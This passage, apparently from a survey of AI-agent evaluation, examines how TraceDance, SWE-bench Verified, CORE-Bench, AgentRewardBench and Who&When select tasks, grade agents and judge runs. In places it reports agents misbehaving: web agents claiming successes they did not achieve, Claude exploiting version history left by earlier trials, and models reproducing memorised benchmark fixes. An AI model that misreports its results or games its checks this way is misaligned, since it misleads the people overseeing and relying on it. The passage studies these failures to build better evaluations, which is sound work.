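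Agent B also skips 3.5% of checks in use, but the 500 situations it overlooks are unrelated to A's. On the test set made from A's failures, it will skip only about 12 checks, again 3.5%. B looks ten times as reliable as A, although the two are equally good. A team that replaced A with B would therefore see a large improvement on its test even if its users saw none. Collecting failures from both agents would make the comparison fairer.

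Real models share many weaknesses, so the distortion is usually smaller. Researchers had found it well before there were agents to test. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, removed easy questions from language tests, using 18 models in turn to decide which questions were easy. Scores fell, and the ranking of the tested models could depend on which model was used to filter. In smaller experiments with questions that people had written to defeat a particular model, that model's score fell disproportionately. The filtering also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed. TraceDance may have a similar problem, given how often its two human graders disagreed.

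Most of TraceDance's cases come from failures of Doubao models, and one of the nine models tested was a newer Doubao model, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro. Min and colleagues compared its results with the average of the other eight on the same cases. Relative to that average, it did 0.9 percentage points worse on cases from Doubao models than on the rest (interval −2.9 to +1.1). Several unrelated models showed a similar difference, so the newer model doesn't seem to have inherited a large disadvantage on these cases. The older Doubao models that produced most of the failures were not among the nine, so the comparison between A and B remains untested.

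In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult prompts, which earlier models had handled badly, are "not representative of average production traffic". To forecast live use, it relies instead on Deployment Simulation, which gives about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 turns.

Selecting decisions where the agent failed also leaves out those where it was right to go ahead. As with the test based on the GitHub incident, a team should add cases in which the user has already given permission. Otherwise a model that asks for confirmation before every step would score well.

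### What a single turn leaves out

Because the judges see only one turn, a model's score depends on how it divides its work into turns. In 259 of the test cases, some models began by writing a to-do list and others did not. Replies that began with a list passed 4.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the other replies to the same cases. In 91% of the replies that began with a list, the model made no other tool call, so the judges had little more than a plan to grade, even though the required check could have come in the next turn. Williams and colleagues also graded only one turn, but they were counting misbehavior, so a slow start didn't count as a failure.

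The model also has to continue a conversation that another model began, and it may notice that the earlier turns aren't its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models whether they had written the earlier turns in a conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 could often tell on coding tasks but hardly at all in ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Part of this ability came from formatting the test software left in the text. A model that recognizes another model's work might correct it more readily than its own, in which case TraceDance would overestimate how well the model behaves.

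A mistaken step often doesn't decide how a run ends. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the state of failed coding runs at many steps and restarted the agent from each one to measure its chance of success. Four judge models had marked the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success was no lower after the step than before it. In some of these runs the agent could still recover from the marked step, while in others it had no realistic chance left by then. The estimates for single steps are rough, since many rest on about 16 restarts before the step and 16 after it.

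Testing one turn is enough for some behaviors, such as writing a password into a log, because the agent does the damage in that turn. But a check before a deployment can happen in any turn before the agent deploys. To test that fairly, a team could let the model continue with simulated tool results until it either makes the check or deploys without it.

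## SWE-bench Verified: when passing the tests is not success

TraceDance needs LLM judges, whose ratings of whether a reply is good often differ from people's. A finished code change looks easier to grade, because a program can run the project's tests on it. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, works this way. OpenAI published a screened version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that version after finding that many of the tests rejected correct work and that some of the solutions had been in models' training data.

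### How SWE-bench grades a change

The original benchmark dates from 2023. Each task starts from a resolved issue (a bug report or a request) in one of 12 public Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It solves the task only if, after its change, all the fail-to-pass tests pass and all the pass-to-pass tests still pass.

The developers wrote the new tests to check their own fix, so a test may depend on choices that another correct fix would make differently. Some issues were also vague, and some tests failed because of the operating system or the Python version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts that software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks for such problems in 2024, with three working independently on each. The 500 tasks they kept became SWE-bench Verified.

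### The 2026 audit

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were the cause, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

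The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model had trouble with them. Faulty tests are likely to cause such trouble, so the figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that only 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed, or 25 to 50. Some of the disagreement may be about how unfair a test has to be to count as flawed.

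In 49 of the tasks, the tests require details that aren't in the issue. One of these tasks comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make diagrams show the types that programmers have written into their code. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. An agent that produces the right diagrams but gives the function a different name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

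In another 26 tasks, the description leaves out part of the work. For example, an issue from the algebra library SymPy reports that the function `nthroot_mod` misses zero as a solution to certain equations. The developers fixed this together with two other issues about the same function, and their tests cover all three. The agent sees only the issue about the missing zero, so it can fix that and still fail the tests. The last seven tasks had other flaws.

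### Solutions in the training data

OpenAI first noticed the second problem in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1, which is correct.

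OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the solutions and could change its approach as it went. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. All three models could reproduce a solution or specific wording for at least some tasks.

The published examples aren't equally strong:

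- GPT-5.2 received part of an issue title, which said that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It wrote the developers' exact condition, which also covers a missing password. A good programmer could guess the first half from the title, but the second half is harder to explain without memory.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier, according to OpenAI, and produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames.
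- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. But the developers' fix deleted that comment, so the model could have learned it from the old code, which every agent receives anyway.

OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered. The examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores. That they had seen it is unsurprising, since anyone can download the current versions of these libraries, which contain the fixes.

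DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026, or about 475 of the 500 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 tasks in which OpenAI had found no flaw, it must also have passed about 57 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed what the tests required from the style of the surrounding code, or it may have remembered the solutions. The score doesn't show which, and neither is quite the skill the benchmark was supposed to measure.

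### Wrong changes that pass

Tests can also be too weak. The lamp shop's two tests check that the repaired refund program rejects a $60 refund on the $38 lamp and accepts a $38 one. Suppose the coding agent caps all refunds at $50. Both tests pass, but a customer can still get $45 back for the lamp, and nobody can get a full refund on a $225 table.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find tasks like this, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed, and models tend to pass tasks with weak tests.

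In February OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and the same kind of grading. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered this benchmark and looked for weak tests as well. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated them, and a researcher, who made the final decision, found 200 broken. Five engineers per task also reviewed them, working separately from the agents, and found 249 broken.

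The agents and their supervisor identified weak tests as the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. That is between 30 and 69 tasks in which an incomplete fix could pass. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so there may be more such tasks.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark less than five months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8, 2026.

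### Would the maintainers merge it?

A project may not want a change even if it fixes the bug completely. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, from the SWE-bench Verified projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 changes written by AI models for 95 of the 500 tasks. The models were GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

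The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which their projects had all merged years before. METR told them that some changes came from people, but not which ones. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual and either accepted each change or asked for revisions. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes. Standards differ between reviewers and change over time, so METR used this figure as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with 34.9 points without it.

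Those two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If the tests passed a share A of the models' attempts and the maintainers accepted a share M, then:

$$A - M = 34.9 \qquad\qquad A - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2$$

This gives about 58% for the tests and 23% for the maintainers, or 33% after the adjustment. So the maintainers accepted about four in ten of the changes that had passed the tests, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human fixes.

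The baseline acceptance rate for human fixes is uncertain because it rests on only 47 fixes, and METR's error margins don't account for this. The true rate could be between about 55% and 81%. The adjusted gap would shrink to 16 points at the lower end and grow to 30 at the upper end, so its size is uncertain, but the gap is probably real.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere, and some did not fix the reported problem, although they had passed the tests. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models. The gap stayed about as large when METR counted every change that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to mergeable, so matters of taste don't explain the whole gap.

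For several reasons, this should not be read as a comparison of AI with human programmers. The agents had one attempt, whereas the human programmers had usually revised their work after reviewers commented. Better instructions might fix many of the complaints about style. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks their projects normally run. They may also have recognized some of the human fixes, which would make the baseline too high. METR tested no models newer than 2025, so current models may do better.

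Still, METR's maintainers had no stake in the changes they reviewed and had to say what was wrong with them. Merge rates in the field mostly don't measure this kind of independent review, because those developers usually merged their own code.

METR also checked for valid changes that the tests had rejected, and found them in only one of 27 tasks. A difference in method helps explain the apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit. OpenAI's engineers considered whether a test could reject some correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged the changes that agents had actually written. Many of those changes were probably wrong anyway, and the maintainers could turn down a working fix because of its style. The 27 tasks also weren't a random sample.

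### What developers report now

OpenAI now wants benchmarks built from new tasks written by experienced developers, instead of tasks collected from old pull requests. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one such benchmark. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each task, and defined what they would merge. The grading combines tests with rubrics and other checks. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

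OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model that InfoQ (2026) dates to September, has no row for either version of SWE-bench. It gives these coding scores instead, in percent:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE v1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 74.1 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3 | 72.7 | 47.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8 | 67.4 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6 | 73.7 | 53.4 |
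| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1 | 73.8 | 43.6 |

Anthropic has since released a newer model, announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A model's rank in the September scores depends heavily on the benchmark. Gemini 3.8 Flash is second of the five on DeepSWE but far behind on Terminal-Bench, which tests technical jobs on the command line. Claude Fable 5.1 is second on Terminal-Bench and last on DeepSWE.

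Even within a single column, the comparison isn't completely fair. In the FrontierCode runs, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra instruction to follow the project's conventions, avoid unnecessary test files and write "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI mentions no such instruction for the other models, so some of the lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could come from it. The wording was taken from a similar instruction in Codex, so the score may still be a good guide to what Codex users get.

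### Two graders that were wrong

Other benchmarks besides SWE-bench have these faults. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers, using the papers' own code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%, with no change to the model.

Most of the rise came from changing the harness. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, ran the model in Claude Code instead of the benchmark's standard harness, and the score rose to 78%. The benchmark's team confirmed this in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved, from 44% to 62%, but the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in the standard harness. The team no longer assumes that one harness is fair to every model.

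The other 17 points came from repaired grading. To allow for normal variation, the team had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should usually fall. The usual formula for three runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation s is:

$$\bar{x} \pm 4.30\, s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}}$$

If the three runs give 96.1, 96.2 and 96.3, then s is 0.1 and the grader accepts anything from about 95.7 to 96.7. But some programs give the same number every time, so s is zero, the interval shrinks to a single point, and the grader rejects a rounded answer. Anthropic gives the example of a grader that expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12.

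Other tasks had instructions with more than one valid reading. After checking Opus 4.5's answers by hand, the team marked eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth because its data was no longer online. Nobody had noticed these errors when the best agents scored around 20%, because most failures then were real.

Anthropic also describes several faulty tasks in METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures how long a task models can complete. The instructions were to improve a program until it reached a stated score, but the grader accepted only results above that score. An agent that stopped at the target as instructed therefore failed, while one that ignored the target and kept going passed. A developer who used such tasks to choose a model would have favored the one that was worse at following instructions.

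### Testing the grader

Before using a task, a team can test the grader on attempts already known to be right or wrong. The simplest are a reference solution, which should pass, and an empty attempt, which should fail. If the reference solution passes, the task is possible and the grader accepts at least one correct solution. An empty attempt would have exposed the τ-bench airline tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

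These two checks aren't enough, though. In every SWE-bench Verified task, the developers' fix passes the tests and the original code fails at least one. This is true of the Pylint task too, because the developers' fix contains a function called `get_annotation`.

To find that kind of flaw, the team needs several valid solutions that don't copy the reference. It can give a few programmers the description without the tests, confirm by hand that their solutions work, and then run the grader on them. If half the reasonable solutions would fail an overly strict test, one extra solution has a 50% chance of revealing the problem and three have an 87.5% chance. Models can write the solutions more cheaply, but for a public task they may have memorized the original fix and use the same names, in which case the faulty test passes all their solutions.

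The team should also write a few plausible but wrong solutions, such as the $50 cap on refunds. If one passes, the grader needs another test, in this case a $45 refund on the lamp. Vague instructions are harder to catch this way. Anthropic's standard is that two experts in the field, working separately, should agree on whether an attempt passes. It found a Terminal-Bench task that failed this standard because the instructions didn't say where to save a script, but the tests checked only one location.

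When every trial of a task fails, someone should read the traces before blaming the model. The cause is often visible within minutes. It may be an import error for a function nobody mentioned, a correct number with fewer decimal places, or a score exactly on the target.

Some passing traces are worth reading as well. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by looking through the version history left by earlier trials. No check on the final code would have revealed this, because the code could be correct. The remedy was to start each trial in a clean environment.

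## AgentRewardBench and Who&amp;When: judging a run from its record

A program can grade some tasks by comparing τ-bench's final database with a goal state, or by running a project's tests on a code change. Many other tasks have no such check. If someone asks an agent to pick a good hotel for a conference or to summarize last month's complaints, several results would be acceptable, and nobody can list them all in advance. Grading these tasks means reading the record of the run and deciding whether it succeeded. Teams with thousands of runs mostly use an LLM judge for this.

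### What the judge reads

A judge that reads only the final answer takes little compute to run, but it can't tell whether the agent found a hotel's price on a website or made it up. The full trace would show this, but a web agent's trace contains a screenshot, a text version of the page, the agent's reasoning and its action for every step. That may be more than the judge can process, so most judges receive only a selection.

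*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges on 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks. Some judges read the agent's reasoning and actions, plus the last page as a screenshot or a text outline. Another read summaries of how the page had changed at each step. Six experts reviewed the same runs and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had risked side effects, and whether it had repeated actions without making progress. On a subset that two experts labeled, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time, so even a very good judge would not match every label.

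The judges often accepted the agent's own account. One user asked for the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it had the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge passed that run too. In a third run, the user wanted to buy a box of cereal and the agent only added it to the cart, but the judge reported a purchase.

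Showing the judge a screenshot of the final page made surprisingly little difference. When GPT-4o mini judged runs from only the agent's reasoning and actions, 60.7% of the runs it passed were real successes. Adding the screenshot raised this to 64.5%. The judge presumably based most of its verdicts on what the agent had written.

Side effects were much harder to judge. Given the text outline, GPT-4o mini flagged 70.8% of the runs in which the experts had seen a possible side effect, but only 7.2% of its flags were correct, so a person would have to read about 14 flagged runs to find one real case. Given the screenshot instead, it caught only 31.9% of the cases, and its flags were no more accurate.

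These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also bad at spotting the false successes that Advani studied. Advani measured this with AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65, even when it received the full task specification, which the agent had never seen. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. It uses little enough compute to run on all traffic and pick out runs for a person to check, but it needs labeled examples and may stop working if a new agent phrases its closing messages differently.

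### Judges pass too much, rules too little

Precision is the share of runs passed by a grader that really succeeded. Recall is the share of real successes that the grader passed. Dividing recall by precision shows how far the grader's total is off:

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Successes reported per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with text outline | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with text outline | 68.8% | 81.6% | 119 |
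| Judge reading summaries of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% | 157 |
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |

The benchmarks' official rules missed nearly half of the real successes. In one task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule required the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it rejected a full sentence that gave the same answer.

Neither kind of error affects all agents equally. On WebArena, a benchmark of everyday web tasks, Lù and colleagues report these success rates for the same runs:

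| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

GPT-4o's success rate was nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL's according to the experts, but Qwen2.5-VL ranked higher under both the judge and the rules. The judge's estimate was 19 points too high for Qwen2.5-VL and 8 points too high for GPT-4o. The judge was itself GPT-4o, so bias toward its own model doesn't explain the reversed ranking.

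### Correcting a judge's total

Suppose 30% of an agent's runs succeed, and a judge passes 80% of the successes and 15% of the failures. The measured success rate is then 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 34.5%. Of these 34.5 points, 10.5 come from failures, so about 30% of the judge's passes are wrong.

The total looks nearly right because the two kinds of error partly cancel. If the agent improves until 60% of its runs succeed, the same judge will report 54%. Because the judge overstated the agent's earlier success rate and understates the new one, a real gain of 30 points looks like 19.5.

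A team that knows the judge's error rates can undo this. If the judge passes a share s of successes and a share f of failures, and reports a success rate q, then the true rate p follows:

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, (0.345 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.30. To estimate s and f, the team needs runs that people have labeled. Suppose the judge has graded 2,000 runs, and people label a random 200 of them:

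| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, according to people | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Failure, according to people | 21 | 119 | 140 |

These give s = 48/60 and f = 21/140, and the formula returns 30%. But both rates come from few runs, so the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way. The 200 human labels alone also give 30%, with a margin of about 6 points, so in this case ignoring the judge gives a more precise estimate than applying the correction.

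A better approach is to check how often each verdict was right. People found successes in 48 of the 69 runs that the judge passed (69.6%) and in 12 of the 131 that it failed (9.2%). Applying these rates to all 2,000 verdicts, 34.5% of which were passes, gives an estimated success rate of 0.345 × 0.696 + 0.655 × 0.092 = 30%, with a margin of about 5 points. Having the judge grade 2,000 runs therefore reduced the margin about as much as 110 additional human labels would have, which may or may not justify the cost.

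This second method works only if the labeled runs are a random sample of the runs in question. If they come from last month, when the agent was worse, the share of correct passes will have changed. The formula with s and f can still work if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes as before. The WebArena results show that a judge may make different mistakes on a different agent, so a team comparing two agents should label a sample from each.

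### Finding the step that caused a failure

To fix a failing agent system, a developer needs to know where the run went wrong. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. For each run, people marked the agent responsible and the decisive step. The best method at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of runs, but the right step in only 14.2%. *AgenTracer* reports that leading reasoning models generally score below 10% accuracy on this kind of task. It describes a small model, trained to find faulty steps, that outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

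Labeling such runs by hand takes a long time. *Who&When Pro*, the successor to *Who&When*, avoids this by starting from successful runs. It replays each one exactly up to a certain point and inserts an error there, so the faulty step is already known. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, gave three judges 311 of these runs, each 30 steps long. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. These rates are far above 14.2%, but better models don't seem to be the main reason, since Claude Sonnet 5 did no better than the much older GPT-4.1. The runs and labels are different, and inserted errors may be easier to spot.

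A simple word-frequency classifier, given each step separately and without the task, found the error in all 311 runs. A simpler rule, which picked the last step that included the agent's reasoning, found it in 310, because the record contained no reasoning after the inserted error.

The three judges didn't rely on this gap. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9 points. Small models that Xu and Gao had trained on the benchmark's labels scored nearly 100% before the change and lost between 31 and 99 points after it. A developer who chose a judge by its original score would have picked one of these small models, which had mostly learned to find where the reasoning stops.

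Failures that agents produced on their own are a better test. Another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined has 55 of them. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty turn in 30 (54.5%), while a word-frequency classifier found it in 11. The two models do more than recognize telltale words, but they still chose the wrong turn almost half the time.

Without the agent's reasoning in the record, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 311 runs fell by 43.7 points, to about 15%. An operator who doesn't store reasoning will find it much harder to locate errors this way.

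### Why there may be no single faulty step

Suppose the lamp shop's agent looks up order 4417 instead of 4471, reads the policy, refunds the wrong order and tells the customer that her money is on its way. The lookup was the first mistake, but it did no harm by itself, and the agent could have noticed the wrong name on the order before issuing the refund. The refund was the first step that changed anything. If the shop can reverse refunds, even that mistake could have been fixed, and the run failed because the agent stopped without checking.

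*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses a definition that a program can apply to τ-bench. The program replays the run and picks the first change to the database after which the correct actions can no longer produce the goal state. In the lamp example, this is the refund, provided the correct actions don't include reversing it. The definition is precise, but it doesn't identify the mistyped number that started the problem.

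Another common approach looks for the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. This fails when a run contains two fatal mistakes, because correcting only one doesn't save it. Even with one mistake, the later steps can mislead a judge. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that these steps inherit the error and may look more faulty than its source. The message about the refund, for example, is plainly false, while the lookup of order 4417 looks normal.

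Experts also disagree about which steps cause a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone had marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. For example, one expert may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts that it starts by writing code.

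Agreement among annotators depends partly on the question they are asked. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators reached 0.64 when they had to choose the one step where the failure began and 0.72 when they had to name the agent responsible, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *AgentRx* (2026) reports 0.89 for its 170 failed runs. Its diagnostic method derives explicit constraints from the policy and the tool descriptions, and shows which one the agent broke. A developer can check such a claim without trusting the judge's overall impression.

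In and colleagues also let models give several answers. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model blamed them, and compared that ranking with the experts'. A score of 1 means a perfect match. On runs averaging 8 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79, against 0.31 for random rankings. On runs averaging 33 steps, it scored 0.44, against 0.13 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies raised the best score on the longer runs to 0.50.

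They conclude that models did badly on Who&When because it accepts only one answer. That is probably part of the explanation, but the two sets of results can't be compared directly, because ranking scores give credit for near misses and exact accuracy doesn't. The ranking gives developers a short list of suspicious steps, which may be enough to start debugging.

Judging has therefore improved most where the question is narrow, and the evidence that judges can reliably grade a whole run is weaker. TraceDance's panel agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but it graded a single reply against a rubric for one behavior.

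### Grading the result or the path

Anthropic advises grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took. Others object that an agent can finish a task but leak a secret or skip a check along the way, and the result won't show it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, argue that even a correct answer doesn't show what evidence supported it or whether the tool calls were justified. Cao and colleagues, whose work Advani cites, found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench had counted as successes. They relied partly on LLM judges, so false alarms may have inflated these figures, but even 27% is substantial.

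The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic's own sample task for a refund agent requires three tool calls: an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation. The calls can come in any order, and the agent can take other steps.

A compromise, similar to the rule in *CARE*, is to grade the outcome and add a few prohibitions. Suppose the lamp shop requires exactly one $38 refund on order 4471. It also forbids the agent to issue a refund before looking up the policy or to reveal another customer's data. This is how three graders would treat five runs that all end with the correct refund:

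| What the agent did | Outcome only | Fixed sequence | Outcome and prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order, then the policy | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Looked up the policy, then the order | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Never saw the policy | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Looked up both, but put another customer's address in its reply | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Skipped the lookup because the policy was already in its instructions | Pass | Fail | Fail |

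The compromise grades the first four runs correctly but wrongly fails the last, because the prohibition mentions a tool call when the shop cares whether the agent knew the policy. The shop can rewrite the rule, but it will probably discover the problem only by reading a run that failed unfairly.

Prohibitions also catch only what somebody thought to forbid. Asking a judge whether anything else went wrong would cover more, but GPT-4o mini's record on side effects suggests that most of the alarms could be false. A long list of specific checks can also raise many false alarms. If a judge applies ten prohibitions and each check wrongly fails 5% of good runs, independently of the others, about 40% of good runs will fail at least one. It makes sense to keep the list short and use code for as many of the checks as possible.

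Anthropic notes that an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but never issues the refund is better than one that fails immediately, yet both get the same pass/fail score. To give partial credit, a team can name milestones in advance, such as finding the right order, applying the right rule, issuing the refund and telling the customer the truth about the refund.

Averaging these points can be misleading, though. Suppose one agent completes 60% of its tasks and reaches no milestones on the rest, so it scores 0.60. Another completes 40% and reaches three of four milestones on the rest, so it scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.85. The second agent scores higher but leaves more customers without a refund. The team should report the completion rate separately and use the milestones to see where runs fail.

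Leaving a task half-finished can also be worse than not starting it. In τ-bench's airline task, an agent that cancels Mia's ticket but fails to book the new one has completed one of two milestones and left her without a flight. The cancellation should earn credit only if the agent also makes the new booking. Breaking a prohibition should fail the whole run. Otherwise, an agent that reveals a customer's address could still earn most of the points.

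### Reading the logs

A score doesn't show how an agent fails. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 75% accuracy, whose failures could be random, systematic, recoverable or catastrophic. Sebin, Jha and colleagues make the same criticism of benchmarks for IT work in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (2026). Successful runs can also be misleading. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study called AgentLens, which found that many passing runs by coding agents relied on fragile trial and error.

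Experts working for In and colleagues needed about 31 minutes to read a run of around 33 steps. At that rate, one person would need more than 15 hours to read 30 runs. If those runs are a random sample of the failures, there is a 96% chance that they include at least one example of any given problem that causes a tenth of all failures.

Software can help choose what to read. *Agentic CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer, 2026) uses a judge to criticize every step and every run, then groups the criticisms into recurring problems with links to the original steps. In one system with several components, this showed that the planning components, but not those that carried out the plans, referred to tools that didn't exist. A developer can act on that finding, whereas a lower overall score would only have shown that something was wrong.

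Their method is less convincing as a replacement for reading the runs. They compared its findings with errors that people had marked in 117 runs, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. With GPT-5 as the judge, the method scored 0.50 over all errors together, compared with 0.46 for assigning the four most common error types to every run. Its advantage was clearer when every type counted equally, at 0.46 compared with 0.29 for random guesses, so it does detect some of the less common errors. The diagnosis also changed with the judge: for the same runs, an open-weight model produced short, general comments about wasted steps, while GPT-5 more often described specific errors of logic.

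Patterns across many logs need care as well. *Failure as a Process* also cites Mehtiyev and Assunção, who compared 9,374 runs by coding agents and found that longer runs did better on tasks of similar difficulty. Long runs fail more often overall because hard tasks take longer and are more likely to end in failure. The successful runs stood out for gathering context and checking their work, both of which an early cutoff would discourage.

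## What the cases share, and how to build an evaluation set

A team can read logs to find out what goes wrong, then use prepared tasks to test whether a change fixes it. The conclusions they can draw from a test depend on where its tasks came from, how much of the original situation the testers restored, and how they graded the result.

| Case | Source of tasks | Selection rule | Starting state | Steps the agent takes | Grader | Question it can answer |
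|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Written for invented companies | Writers' choice | Fresh copy of a database | Whole conversation with a simulated customer | Program checks the final database and required replies | How reliably does the agent apply a known policy? |
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolved issues in public projects | Engineers' screening | Code before the fix | Whole task | Project's tests | Can the agent write a change that passes these tests? |
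| Harvest | Coding sessions at Meta | One prompt, one merged change, usable tests | Today's code with the change reversed | Whole task | Project's tests | Which models are clearly worse at this company's testable work? |
| Trace2Eval | Sessions with an online coding agent | Same mix of labels as the coding sessions | Files and software rebuilt from the trace | Whole task | LLM judge with a rubric | Does the agent produce something usable when there is no set answer? |
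| TraceDance | Sessions with deployed agents | Moments when an agent misbehaved | Conversation before the decision | One turn, with no tool calls executed | Three LLM judges | Would another model respond better here? |
| Deployment Simulation | Recent live conversations | Random | Conversation so far, simulated tools | One reply, with any tool calls in it | LLM judge | How often will a new model misbehave in ordinary use? |
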